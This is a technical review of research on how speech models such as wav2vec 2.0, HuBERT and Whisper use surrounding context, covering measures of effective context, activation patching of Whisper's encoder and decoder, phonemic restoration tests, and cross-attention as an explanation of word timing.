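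Unrelated context lowered Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's score slightly, to 43.2 percent in Mandarin and 41.4 in English. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model mostly on implicit contexts, with some empty and some unrelated ones, its scores with implicit context rose to 83.2 and 85.1 percent. Its scores without context barely changed, at 45.6 and 44.2, so the model had become better at using relevant context rather than at recognizing the target words in general. A version trained without unrelated contexts scored even higher with implicit context, at 87.0 and 88.1 percent, but only 38.1 and 37.1 with unrelated context.

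The benchmark uses synthetic speech, and software did most of the checks on its sentences. It also tests the effect of text that comes before the utterance, whereas *les* is part of the utterance. Its results therefore fit the French finding that written context can strongly influence a recognizer, but they do not show how an encoder uses a spoken cue.

Homophones also matter in speech translation, where choosing the wrong word changes the meaning of the output. *Speech Sense Disambiguation*, from 2024, introduced a homophone dictionary and a training method that masks homophones and teaches the model to separate their meanings. The method improved translation from English into German, Spanish and French. Higher translation scores show that a model handles ambiguous words better, but tracing the improvement to a particular cue would require an intervention like the one Mohebbi and colleagues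 used.

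## How much context self-supervised speech encoders use

The French study used wav2vec 2.0 encoders that had already been fine-tuned to produce text, so its homophone results do not show how much context such models use after self-supervised training alone. Meng and colleagues therefore measured the effective context of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM before any fine-tuning. All three models can access the whole recording. Earlier evidence that speech transformers use much less of it was indirect, because it came from attention maps, modified architectures and probes.

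### Truncation and influence

The simpler of their two measures is truncation. It keeps a window of $2W+1$ frames centred on frame $t$, cuts away the rest of the recording and runs the model again:

$$d\Big(\big[f(x_1,\dots,x_T)\big]_t,\ \big[f(x_{t-W},\dots,x_{t+W})\big]_t\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the computation up to a chosen layer and $[\cdot]_t$ selects the vector for frame $t$. The difference $d$ can be the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, or the change in error rate of a classifier that predicts phones (individual speech sounds) from them. Removing one frame at a time would reveal little, because its neighbours contain much of the same information. The window is based on the assumption that a model uses as much context before a frame as after it.

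The Jacobian measure needs no such assumption. It uses the influence $s(t,\tau)$ of a tiny change in the input frame $x_\tau$ on the vector $h_t$. Written out over the $K$ numbers in the input frame and the $D$ numbers in the vector, it is

$$s(t,\tau) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial h_{t,d}}{\partial x_{\tau,k}}\right)^2}$$

Computing this takes $D$ backward passes through the network for every frame, which is 768 in the base models. Meng and colleagues then add up the influence at each time shift $\sigma$ over all frames of all recordings $n$, and divide by the total within the window. They call the result relative influence:

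$$S(\sigma) = \frac{\sum_n\sum_t s_n(t,t+\sigma)}{\sum_{\sigma'=-W}^{W}\sum_n\sum_t s_n(t,t+\sigma')}$$

They compare layers using a single number called contextualization, $1 - S(0)$, which is the share of the influence that does not come from the centre frame.

Take a recording of five frames with the following influences, where each row is an output frame and each column an input frame:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 6 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 6 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 6 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

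The diagonal sums to 30, the two lines next to it to 8 each, and the next two to 3 each, for a total of 52. With $W = 2$, the relative influence is 30/52 = 0.58 at the centre. On each side, it is 0.15 one frame away and 0.06 two frames away. Contextualization is 22/52 = 0.42.

The middle row alone would give 0.50. The other rows lower the result because frames near the edges have fewer neighbours. In a 7.8-second recording, about a quarter of the frames have no frame 2 seconds ahead of them, so relative influence somewhat understates distant context. Contextualization also ignores distance. It would still be 0.42 if all 22 units of outside influence came from two frames away, so a high value shows that other frames matter a great deal, but not how far away they are.

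### Context across the layers

Meng and colleagues ran the truncation test on the 12-layer HuBERT, with Wall Street Journal recordings that averaged 7.8 seconds. The windows ranged from a single frame to 8 seconds. In every layer, a window of 2 seconds in total gave phone error rates similar to those for the full recording. But the vectors kept changing until the window reached about 4 seconds, so the researchers put HuBERT's effective context at about 2 seconds on either side of a frame.

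These limits are rough because no windows were tested between 0.8 and 2 seconds or between 2 and 4 seconds. The phone errors could have levelled off anywhere in the first range, and the vectors anywhere in the second. Truncating the audio may also make HuBERT seem to use more context than it does. HuBERT learned from much longer stretches of speech, so a 0.4-second clip is unusual input, and its vectors could change for that reason alone.

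To have a reference for the Jacobian results, Meng and colleagues trained three 6-layer transformers on labeled data, one each to predict the pitch, phone and word at each frame. Influence dropped quickly with distance in all three and was roughly equal in both directions. Pitch tracking used the least context, phone classification more, and word classification the most. This ordering makes the measure credible, because a word lasts longer than a phone, and pitch can largely be read from the sound at a given moment.

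The self-supervised models showed the same sharp, roughly symmetric drop. Their contextualization rose from layer 1 to about layer 7 of 12 and then levelled off. It stayed below that of the supervised phone classifier, although the paper's abstract calls the two similar. An untrained transformer had a narrow effective context that widened gradually through all its layers, so most of the rise in the other models must come from training.

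The comparison with the phone classifier is limited because the supervised models differ from the self-supervised ones in more than their task. They have half as many layers, take spectrograms as input, and were trained on 81 hours of speech instead of 960. Despite using a wider context, they had slightly higher error rates for phones and words than probes on the self-supervised models.

The Jacobian scores also measure more than attention. Meng and colleagues took the derivative with respect to the output of the convolutional feature extractor, intending to measure only the transformer layers. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the 2.6-second convolution that encodes position comes after the feature extractor, so some of the influence may arise before the first attention layer. This would affect the scores of the lowest layers most.

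Layers with higher contextualization generally gave lower error rates for both phones and words. Phone errors fell steadily from the first layer, while word errors stayed high in the first few layers and began to fall only after contextualization reached a certain level. This fits the idea that recognizing a word requires a minimum of context, but many other properties also change with depth, so the correlation does not show that higher contextualization causes lower error rates.

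The last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 broke the pattern. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, also found unusual behavior in the model's late layers, using measures unrelated to context. At layer 11 of the base model, the vectors of an utterance collapsed into far fewer dimensions, almost as few as in a spectrogram, and near the end of the network they became much more sensitive to noise and pitch shifts. HuBERT and WavLM showed neither change. The exception is therefore probably a peculiarity of wav2vec 2.0's final layers rather than a fault in the Jacobian measure.

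The influence curves are so steep that Meng and colleagues plot them only up to 0.7 seconds from the centre, yet truncation changes the vectors up to 2 seconds away. Both results can be true because many small influences can add up. There are 130 frames between 0.7 and 2 seconds from the centre, counting both sides. If each supplied only 0.1 percent of the influence, together they would supply 13 percent, enough to shift a vector noticeably when truncation removes them all at once.

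### Running HuBERT on live speech

If HuBERT needs only a short stretch of sound, it should be able to process speech as it arrives. Meng and colleagues tested this by sliding a window over the recording and recognizing phones from layer 9, without retraining the model or the classifier.

| Past context | Future context | Phone error rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | unlimited | 11.9 |
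| unlimited | 400 ms | 12.5 |
| 2 s | 400 ms | 13.7 |

In the last condition, the error rate rises by 1.8 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives this increase as 1.5 percent, including in the version that Meng and colleagues published at Interspeech. The 1.5 appears to be a slip, because the introduction's figure of 0.6 percent for unlimited history matches the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase in the last condition would be 15 percent.

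Cutting the history to 2 seconds worsened the result by 1.2 points, twice as much as limiting the future to 400 milliseconds. This seems to conflict with the truncation test, in which phone errors with 1 second of context on either side were "similar" to those with the full recording, but "similar" probably allows for differences of about a point. The streaming test also covers only phones. A model could keep nearly all its accuracy on them while losing information about grammar, and a test with the French homophones would show whether it does.

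Later work on streaming treats missing future context as a more serious problem. *Online Register for Dual-Mode Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) studies models pre-trained to process both complete recordings and live speech. Their attention patterns differ between the two modes because live speech has no future frames to attend to. The paper proposes adding learned vectors to each chunk of audio as placeholders for the frames still to come.

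Another way to limit context is to retrain the model. In *On-device Streaming Discrete Speech Units*, Choi, Someki and colleagues (2025) restricted the attention window in every layer of WavLM-large and fine-tuned it to reproduce the sound units that the full model assigns to each frame. A separate recognizer turned those units into text. Wider windows helped, but each increase helped less. Windows that covered both past and future did much better than equally wide windows on one side only, and neither past nor future context was clearly more useful. This agrees with the symmetric influence curves, which came from a smaller model and a different method.

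The remaining errors are a poor measure of context, though. Choi and colleagues report performance drops of 57 and 83 percent on two English test sets even with the widest windows, which let each layer attend to 64 frames on either side. Across 21 such layers, information can travel almost 27 seconds in each direction, longer than most recordings. Much of the loss must therefore come from something other than limited context, such as errors in reproducing the units. Consistent with this, letting the model combine the vectors of several layers reduced the drops to 18 and 40 percent without widening the windows.

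### Short context and distant cues

An effective context of 2 seconds on either side is usually more than enough to cover a determiner and its noun. At the average word length in the French recordings, the noun ends less than half a second after the determiner, and an adjective in between roughly doubles that distance. Both distances fit within the 2-second window at which HuBERT's phone errors levelled off, and the shorter one is within the 0.7 seconds where most of the influence is concentrated. The cue contribution that Mohebbi and colleagues found in the fine-tuned XLSR-53 is therefore compatible with a short effective context.

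A single cue can also matter a great deal even when average influence is small. The Jacobian norm combines changes in all directions of a vector, but grammatical number may be encoded in only one. Suppose the centre frame changes each of 768 directions by 1, and the determiner changes only the direction for number, by 3. The determiner's influence is then 3, about a ninth of the centre frame's $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, although its effect on the number direction is three times as large. Relative influence is also averaged over all frames in all recordings, and most frames have no ambiguous spelling to resolve.

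Value zeroing might give a different result from either of the measures Meng and colleagues used, because the three methods change different things.

| Measure | Change | Layers included | Possible blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | a tiny change to one input frame | all up to the chosen layer | a cue whose effect has reached its maximum |
| Truncation | removal of all input outside a window | all up to the chosen layer | which of the removed frames mattered |
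| Value zeroing | removal of one word's value vectors | one | information that moved in earlier layers |

The Jacobian can miss a cue that a feature depends on because it measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a feature for "plural" equals twice the strength of the cue, up to a maximum of 1. A clear *les* with a strength of 0.8 puts the feature at its maximum. Weakening the cue to 0.79 makes no difference, so the Jacobian is zero, yet removing *les* would switch the feature off. Truncation would detect this effect if the window excluded *les*. Value zeroing would detect it only in a layer where the information came directly from *les*.

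Truncation removes all the words outside the window at once, so it can reveal a cue that several of them share, which value zeroing can miss. But unlike value zeroing, it also makes the model redistribute its attention over the remaining frames.

### What the context contributes

The range of context does not show what a model takes from it. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for the neighbouring phones in single frames from large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. To find a direction for "the previous phone is voiced", for example, they averaged the vectors of frames that followed a voiced phone and subtracted the average for frames that followed an unvoiced one:

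$$v^{-1}_{\text{voicing}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h \mid \text{previous phone voiced}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h \mid \text{previous phone unvoiced}\big]$$

They did the same for the current and next phones, and for phones two places away. The directions for different positions were nearly at right angles, so a frame can encode the previous phone's voicing separately from the current phone's. The vectors became shorter with distance from the current phone, much as influence does.

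A frame's own audio could also contain some of this information, because the mouth starts moving toward the next sound during the current one. With spectrograms, however, Choi and colleagues could identify a phone's features only from frames within that phone. With WavLM vectors, they could also identify them from frames in the phones on either side, so the transformer must have brought in at least part of the information.

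In WavLM, the switch from "next phone" to "current phone" coincided with the boundary human annotators had marked. The span of context therefore seems to depend on the units of speech rather than a fixed number of milliseconds, so an effective context in seconds is an average over fast and slow speech. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) describes a similar pattern for whole words. On average, HuBERT's vectors trace a rough circle over the course of a word, and the circle is larger for longer words. However, training does not seem to account for the whole pattern, because an untrained HuBERT also produced a flattened circle. An untrained Whisper encoder did not, possibly because it lacks HuBERT's wide position convolution.

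De Heer Kloots, Parvizi and Gwilliams (2025), in *The role of context in neural representational alignment*, gave the base wav2vec 2.0 a word from an audiobook on its own, with 5, 10 or 20 preceding words, or with 5 or 10 words on each side. The vectors differed most between words with and without context, and between preceding and surrounding context. The number of context words mattered less. We would expect this if the effective context is short, since five words of average length in the French recordings last about 1.8 seconds, and anything further away is near or beyond the limit measured for HuBERT.

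A probe could read the number of syllables about as well from an isolated word as from a word in context, but context helped more with part of speech, such as noun or verb, especially in deeper layers. The unnatural start and end left by cutting a word out of running speech probably don't explain this difference, because they should make syllables harder to count too. The result is good evidence that wav2vec 2.0 uses neighbouring words for grammatical information before it is trained on any text.

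Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, use Mandarin tones to show that speech models can also leave nearby context unused. A low-falling tone starts higher after a tone that ends high, so it sounds more like a high-falling one. Listeners compensate by hearing the same ambiguous syllable as low-falling more often after a high ending. The researchers created about 13,700 series of syllables that changed from one tone to the other in 14 steps, and placed different tones before them. They compared a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin audio with one fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed speech.

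In the model trained without transcripts, the ambiguous syllables moved no closer to the low-falling tone in any layer when the preceding syllable ended high. Adding a preceding syllable changed the vectors slightly, but not in the direction that compensation requires. The fine-tuned model showed a small shift in its later layers. The preceding syllable is well within every estimate of the effective context, so limited context cannot explain why the model trained without transcripts did not compensate. Kirby and colleagues describe contextualization and compensation as separate.

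In their second method, classifiers trained to tell the two tones apart did respond to the preceding tone, even with vectors from the model trained without transcripts. The overall similarity between vectors can miss a change in one direction that a classifier detects, just as the Jacobian norm can miss a cue for number. But the classifiers were trained on syllables in whole utterances and tested on short clips, and with isolated syllables their answers differed sharply from those of listeners. In an earlier study by de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, a wav2vec 2.0 model without fine-tuning did adjust an ambiguous sound between *r* and *l* to what English allows in that position. Kirby and colleagues cite this result and suggest that tones are harder because pitch also varies with the speaker and the intonation of the sentence.

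### Silent frames and attention sinks

Averages over all frames can hide positions with a special role. Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, found that HuBERT gathers speaker information in silent frames. They added silence to the start of each recording, equal to a tenth of its length, and trained a classifier to identify the speaker from one fragment at a time. Accuracy was 49.9 percent for the silent fragment and between 33.7 and 41.6 percent for the ten speech fragments.

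Added silence contains no voice, so this information must have entered its frames from the speech. Some of it also seems to have moved out of the spoken fragments, since accuracy for the first fragment of speech was 41.8 percent without the added silence and 33.7 percent with it. The information need not have moved far, because in a ten-second recording every frame of added silence is within a second of speech.

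A silent frame that collects information is not necessarily an attention sink, though the two are similar. Attention sinks are positions, such as BERT's separators, that attract attention but contribute little. Feng and colleagues measured what silent frames take in, whereas a sink is defined by how much other positions attend to it. A silent frame could both collect information and act as a sink, but only an analysis of its attention weights and value vectors would show whether it does.

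No such analysis of a self-supervised speech encoder appears to have been published as of October 2026. The nearest is *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025), which examines recognizers that pass sound and lip movements to a language model. It reports sinks in the language model. The sink at the first token was there before the model learned to process speech, and others appeared at later tokens during fine-tuning.

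There also appears to be no value zeroing study of an encoder trained only on audio. A straightforward experiment would be to run XLSR-53 on the French sentences before and after fine-tuning and compare the determiner's contribution in each layer. If the peaks in the middle layers were already present before fine-tuning, masked prediction would have been enough for the model to connect a noun with its determiner. If they appeared only afterwards, the model would have learned the connection from being trained to spell.

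## Whether Whisper uses context in its encoder or its decoder

Whisper's encoder also learns from transcripts, but only through a decoder that can supply some of the context itself. In the French homophone study, Whisper relied mainly on the written determiner, which suggested that it uses context in its decoder. But in August 2025, *Beyond Transcription* concluded from experiments on a larger Whisper model that the encoder carries information about which words are likely, and that this information can override what the speaker said. The March 2026 version, in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI, gives the same patching results.

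### Words that do not fit the sentence

The researchers used a speech synthesizer to create 700 sentences, each with a word that is unlikely in context but sounds like a more likely one. In one example, the voice says "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". A recognizer writes *lice* if it relies on the sound and *rice* if it relies on the context.

They tested Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers, and Qwen2-Audio. According to the paper, Qwen2-Audio uses the same encoder without further training and passes its output to a language model with seven billion parameters. Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 sentences and Qwen2-Audio in 251, with the rest of the transcript correct in every case.

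If both models use the same encoder, their decoders start from the same vectors, so the difference of 98 errors must arise after the encoder. The larger language model apparently gives more weight to what usually follows *white*. The counts do not show whether the errors that both models make arise in the encoder or the decoder, since both decoders could have learned that *white rice* is the more common phrase.

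Some errors may also have nothing to do with context, since a synthetic *l* can sound like an *r*. The paper reports no test in which the same recording of *lice* appears in a neutral sentence, so it is hard to tell how many of the 153 errors Whisper would have made anyway.

### Activation patching

To find out which parts of the models were responsible, the researchers used activation patching. An activation is the output that a component, such as one layer's attention block, computes for a given input. Patching replaces it with the activation from a different input:

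1. Run the model on the sentence with *lice*, which it transcribes as *rice*.
2. Run it on a recording of white noise and store the activations.
3. Run it on the sentence again, but replace the activation of one component with the one from the noise.
4. Let the rest of the model continue as usual and check whether the transcript now contains *lice*.
5. Repeat this for the other components of the encoder and the decoder.

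The replacement can be partial:

$$\tilde{a}_C = (1-\alpha)\,a_C^{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,a_C^{\text{ref}}$$

Here $a_C^{\text{orig}}$ is the activation of component $C$ for the sentence and $a_C^{\text{ref}}$ is its activation for the noise. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the original activation unchanged, $\alpha = 1$ replaces it with the noise activation, and values in between blend the two. The paper allows any positive $\alpha$ but does not give the values used for its results.

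| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual errors | 153 of 700 | 251 of 700 |
| Spoken word restored through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Spoken word restored through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |
| Spoken word restored in total | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |

Adding noise to one component of the encoder often restored the spoken word. This is surprising because, if the encoder only analysed sound, the noise should have weakened the evidence for *l* and left the decoder even more dependent on context. *Beyond Transcription* takes this as direct evidence that some of the contextual bias originates in the encoder.

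But patching the decoder worked almost as often. If the total counts every sentence that at least one route restored, both routes worked for 120 of Whisper's 153 errors, only the encoder for 10, and only the decoder for 6. For most errors, then, the experiment does not favour either location.

We expect this overlap whenever a model adds evidence from two sources. Suppose the sound favours *lice* by 1 and the decoder's knowledge of context favours *rice* by 1.5, so *rice* wins by 0.5. A decoder patch that reduces the contextual evidence to 0.8 restores *lice*. An encoder patch that happens to raise the acoustic evidence to 2.1 also restores *lice*, even though all the contextual evidence in this example comes from the decoder.

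An encoder patch could have such an effect by chance, because the researchers tried many patches. The encoder has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks and the decoder has 96, and the researchers also patched single attention heads. The paper appears to count a sentence as restored if any of these patches works. If each encoder block had an independent 3 percent chance of restoring the word, at least one would succeed in 86 percent of sentences, close to the 85 percent in the table. Real patches are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how small each block's chance could be.

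The choice of sentences adds to the problem. Whisper had made a contextual error in all of them, and it probably rated the spoken word almost as likely as the word it chose, so a disturbance that stopped it from producing *rice* would often make it produce *lice*. The paper does not report the obvious control, which is to apply the same patches to the 547 sentences without a contextual error. If the patches turned correct words into wrong ones just as often, they would be disrupting the model in general rather than removing a bias toward context.

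White noise also makes the result harder to interpret than other replacements would. In the study of gendered biographies, the replacement vectors came from a text that differed only in gender, so a change in the prediction could be traced to gender. White noise differs from the sentence in every respect. It replaces the component's whole output, so the results cannot show whether the bias came from *white* or from another word.

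A second experiment in the same paper examined why Whisper sometimes gets stuck and repeats a phrase many times. The researchers collected 102 Japanese and English recordings prone to this, and either patched decoder components with activations from clean speech or set them to zero. Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76 percent of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13 percent. Intervening on just one of the 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1 percent. Intervening on self-attention or the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect, so disruption alone cannot explain the result. The paper does not break down the *lice* and *rice* result by layer or type of component.

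### Meaning in the encoder

The researchers also looked for word meaning in the encoder. They synthesized speech for terms from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, then trained linear classifiers on the encoder's vectors to distinguish between two categories at a time. Some pairs were already fairly easy to separate in layers 18 to 21. Average accuracy was highest in the last layer, at 85.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

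The details of this average are uncertain. The main text of the 2025 version mentions 66 pairs of categories, but the appendix mentions 47. The 11 categories in the appendix would give 55. The appendix describes vectors of 768 numbers, the width of Whisper-small, but large-v3 uses 1,280. Scores such as 96.7 and 93.3 percent match 29 and 28 correct answers out of 30, so each pair probably had a test set of only about 30 terms.

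A classifier could also separate some categories by sound. Many country names end in *-ia* or *-land*, and countries were the easiest category to identify, averaging 91.2 percent. Similar endings cannot be the whole explanation, because academic subjects, many of which end in *-ics* or *-ology*, reached only 73.0 percent. Training a classifier on the spectrograms would show how well the categories can be separated by sound alone.

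The recordings in this experiment were of single terms, so the encoder had no neighbouring words to use as context. The result makes it more plausible that the encoder could use *white* to favour *rice*, because some information about word meaning may be available in it, but the experiment does not show the encoder doing so.

### What the decoder adds

The researchers skipped the top layers of the encoder and gave the decoder the vectors from an intermediate layer, a method they call the encoder lens. They tested this on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. With the lower layers, Whisper mostly produced nothing or only punctuation. With layers 20 to 27, it sometimes produced a fluent sentence that began like the recording and then diverged from it. For example, it transcribed a passage that starts "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27 on, Whisper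 often repeated itself, and it produced correct transcripts only with the last two layers.

Qwen2-Audio behaved differently. For 390 of the 400 recordings, it produced "Kids are talking by the door" when its decoder was given vectors from at least one intermediate layer. It may have memorized this sentence from a collection of emotional speech. If the two models share an encoder, their decoders received the same vectors, so each decoder must have invented its own text. This is good evidence that the decoders fill gaps with text they have learned to predict, although vectors from intermediate layers are unusual input for them.

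Qwen2-Audio also produced accurate transcripts from the last five encoder layers, while Whisper did so only from the last two. The information needed for transcription must therefore have been present in layers where Whisper's decoder could not use it. A poor transcript from an intermediate layer does not prove that the layer lacks this information.

The choice of a word becomes visible late in the decoder. The researchers converted each decoder layer's vectors into word predictions for 600 recordings in six languages, including French. The probability of the token that Whisper eventually wrote stayed low until about layer 20 of 32, then rose steeply. From about layer 29, the next token in the transcript also appeared among the top ten candidates much more often. Whisper may predict this next token from the text, but it may also get it from the audio, because cross-attention has access to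 the whole recording.

### Restoring missing sounds

Another way to look for context in the encoder is to test it on words with missing sounds. When a cough or a burst of noise replaces a speech sound, people often hear the word as complete. This effect, called phonemic restoration, is stronger in real words than in invented ones, and it disappears when silence replaces the sound.

Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen, in *Under the Hood* (*Computer Speech & Language*, 2026), tested for something similar in the encoders of Whisper-large-v3 and a large wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on English. They paired 30 English words with 30 pseudowords that had the same stress pattern and last two syllables, such as *taxonomy* with *nastonomy*. The target was an *m*, *n*, *r* or *l* at the start of the final syllable. If an encoder has learned the word *taxonomy*, it should recover the missing *m* more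 easily there than in *nastonomy*.

Each item came in five versions. The first was clean, the second had equally loud noise added over the target, and the third had noise in place of the target. The last two had silence in its place, one with a wide window that also removed most traces of the target from the neighbouring sounds, and the other with a narrow window that kept those traces. Small classifiers were then used to predict, from the vectors at the target's position, where in the mouth the sound is formed, how it is formed and whether it is voiced.

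Replacing the target with noise did the most harm in both encoders, significantly more than replacing it with silence. Human restoration shows the opposite pattern. The models seem to have treated the noise as speech, since most of the wrong answers were fricatives, noisy sounds such as *s* (74 percent for wav2vec 2.0 and 56 percent for Whisper in their best layers).

Whisper's encoder clearly benefited from traces of the target sound in the neighbouring sounds. The odds of identifying how the target is formed were about ten times as high with the narrow silent gap as with the wide one. The encoder therefore uses very local context, but attention may not account for all of this effect, because a frame entering Whisper's first layer already covers about 65 milliseconds, and a consonant is often not much longer.

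Knowledge of words helped only wav2vec 2.0. The table shows the odds of a correct answer in words divided by the odds in pseudowords, so 1 means no difference. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Property | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Where the sound is formed | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.5) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.4) |
| How the sound is formed | 2.5 (1.7 to 3.7) | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.5) |

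This fits the French results, in which wav2vec 2.0 also used more context than Whisper's encoder. The intervals are compatible with a small word advantage in Whisper, but probably not one as large as in wav2vec 2.0.

However, these figures combine all five versions, including the clean one, so they show that wav2vec 2.0 represents sounds more clearly in real words, but not that words help more when a sound is missing. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. The *n*, *r* and *l* are all formed at the ridge behind the upper teeth, as are many of the most common English consonants, so a classifier that guessed this place whenever it was unsure would be right for 47 of the 60 items. Because the words and pseudowords are paired, such guesses would help both equally and should have little effect on the comparison between them.

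It is also unclear why the models differ. Gessinger and colleagues suggest that pseudowords are less unusual for Whisper because they consist of word pieces in its vocabulary. Another possibility is that Whisper relies on its decoder for word knowledge. Gessinger and colleagues did not examine the decoder or the transcripts, so Whisper might still write *taxonomy* correctly when its encoder has not recovered the *m*.

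The gap between Whisper's encoder and wav2vec 2.0 narrowed with depth. The odds of identifying how a sound is formed were about nine times as high for wav2vec 2.0 as for Whisper in the first third of the layers, but only 1.4 times as high in the last third. The French study found its few signs of agreement in the late layers of Whisper-medium's encoder, and the encoder lens produced correct text only at the very top. Any contextual information in Whisper's encoder is therefore most likely in its upper layers.

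In a bachelor's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, *Ganong-like lexical effects and categorical bias in neural ASR*, Dawid (2026) created sounds between *d* and *t* in 11 steps and placed them before *-ash* and *-ask*. Listeners in such experiments tend to hear the real word, *dash* or *task*. In the last layer of a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, the boundary between *d* and *t* moved in this direction by about three-quarters of a step, but in the previous layer it moved the other way. The thesis used only two series of sounds, so this is weak support for an effect of word knowledge. Dawid did not measure such a shift in Whisper and compared only how abruptly its vectors changed from *d* to *t*.

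### Do the findings conflict?

The French and English experiments involve different kinds of ambiguity. *Lice* and *rice* differ in their first sound, so an encoder can distinguish them by identifying that sound, and context can influence the identification. *Livre* and *livres* sound the same, so the encoder would have to add information about number to frames whose sound doesn't contain it. Doing so would be of little use in Whisper when the decoder has already written *les*.

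Whisper could therefore use context in both places, in the encoder to identify what the speaker said and in the decoder to spell it. The studies also used different models. The French study tested no model larger than Whisper-medium, and the larger encoder of large-v3 may contain more information about number.

The methods also support different conclusions.

| Method | Observation | Conclusion it supports | Question it leaves open |
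|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | a classifier can read a property from the vectors | the information is present | whether the model uses it |
| Activation patching | replacing a component's activation changes the transcript | the component can affect the output | whether the component was the source of the contextual bias |
| Value zeroing | removing one word's value vectors changes another word's vectors | the first word contributed to the second in that layer | whether the change affects the transcript |

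In *Beyond Transcription*, a linear classifier identified the speaker's gender from the encoder's vectors with 94.6 percent accuracy. Qwen2-Audio, which works from that encoder's output, was right only 87.8 percent of the time when asked for the speaker's gender. The encoder's vectors therefore contained information that the rest of the model did not fully use. The same could be true of the semantic categories.

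Of the three methods, only value zeroing identifies which word information came from, but its negative result for Whisper's encoder covers only the effect of French determiners on their nouns. The determiners' frames changed the nouns' frames little more than in an untrained model. Other context, such as the meaning of nearby words, could still have a strong effect. Nobody appears to have applied value zeroing to sentences like the one with *lice*. Doing so would show whether *white* changes the encoder's vectors for the following word, and replacing *white* with a neutral word for comparison would show whether that change moves *l* toward *r*.

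Current evidence that Whisper uses context is stronger for its decoder than for its encoder. Removing one written word had a large effect on Whisper's confidence, and two decoders produced very different text from what was reportedly the same encoder output. The encoder may also carry contextual expectations, but the evidence for this is mainly a patching experiment that lacked the controls needed to separate bias from general disruption.

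### Cues that come after the word

French homophones can test the encoder without help from the decoder's text. *Leur livre est tombé* ("their book fell") and *leurs livres sont tombés* ("their books fell") sound the same until the verb. Whisper has to spell the first two words before writing anything that reveals their number. If it spells them correctly in both sentences, it must have used the sound of the verb, which comes later in the recording.

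The encoder could mix that information into the frames of the noun, or the decoder's cross-attention could read it directly from the frames of the verb. To test which happens, an analyst could insert the same recording of *leur livre* before both verbs, so that the frames line up exactly, and then replace the encoder's final vectors for those two words in the plural sentence with the vectors from the singular sentence. If Whisper then wrote *leur livre*, its encoder must have moved the grammatical number into those frames. If it still wrote *leurs livres*, the decoder must have obtained the number from elsewhere in the encoder's output, most likely from the frames of the verb.

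## Cross-attention compared with perturbation-based explanations

When Whisper's decoder writes a token, each cross-attention head distributes a total weight of one over the frames of the encoder's output, and in some heads most of it falls where the speaker says the word. Software uses these weights to give each transcribed word a start and an end time. Inferring which sounds the model relied on is harder, because each frame of the encoder's output may contain information from elsewhere in the recording. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference by masking parts of the recording and comparing the effects with the weights.

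### Timing words with attention

To time words, the software arranges the weights in a matrix with one row per token and one column per frame. Dynamic time warping then finds the best path through the matrix that moves forward in both text and time. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which introduced a version of Whisper fine-tuned for more precise timestamps, justifies the method by assuming the decoder puts the most weight on the frames most relevant to the current token.

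Few cross-attention heads track word boundaries well. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) examined the 384 cross-attention heads of Whisper-medium on TIMIT, a corpus of read English with hand-marked phonetic boundaries. For each recording, they picked the head that best matched the true word boundaries. With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, these heads reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false boundaries, of 76.0 out of 100. When the decoder was given the transcript letter by letter, the score rose to 90.4, close to the Montreal Forced Aligner's 91.0. Averaging all 384 heads gave only 42.4. Using the true boundaries to choose the best head inflates the result, but a selection based only on how concentrated the weights were still reached 80.7.

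Cross-attention weights can give accurate word times and still be a poor explanation. If a model uses *les* to spell *livres*, a faithful map for *livres* should highlight both words, which would make its timing of *livres* less accurate. A test against word boundaries therefore gives higher scores to maps that leave out context.

### When the encoder moves information

*The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (2024) describes an extreme case of misleading cross-attention. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues trained speech recognizers with a 12-layer Conformer encoder on 960 hours of audiobooks. In 12 of 13 training runs, the encoder reversed the recording, so cross-attention ran from the end of the encoder's output for the first words to the beginning for the last. The best reversed model still had a word error rate of 6.6 percent on difficult speech, compared with 5.8 percent for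 a model that kept the normal order.

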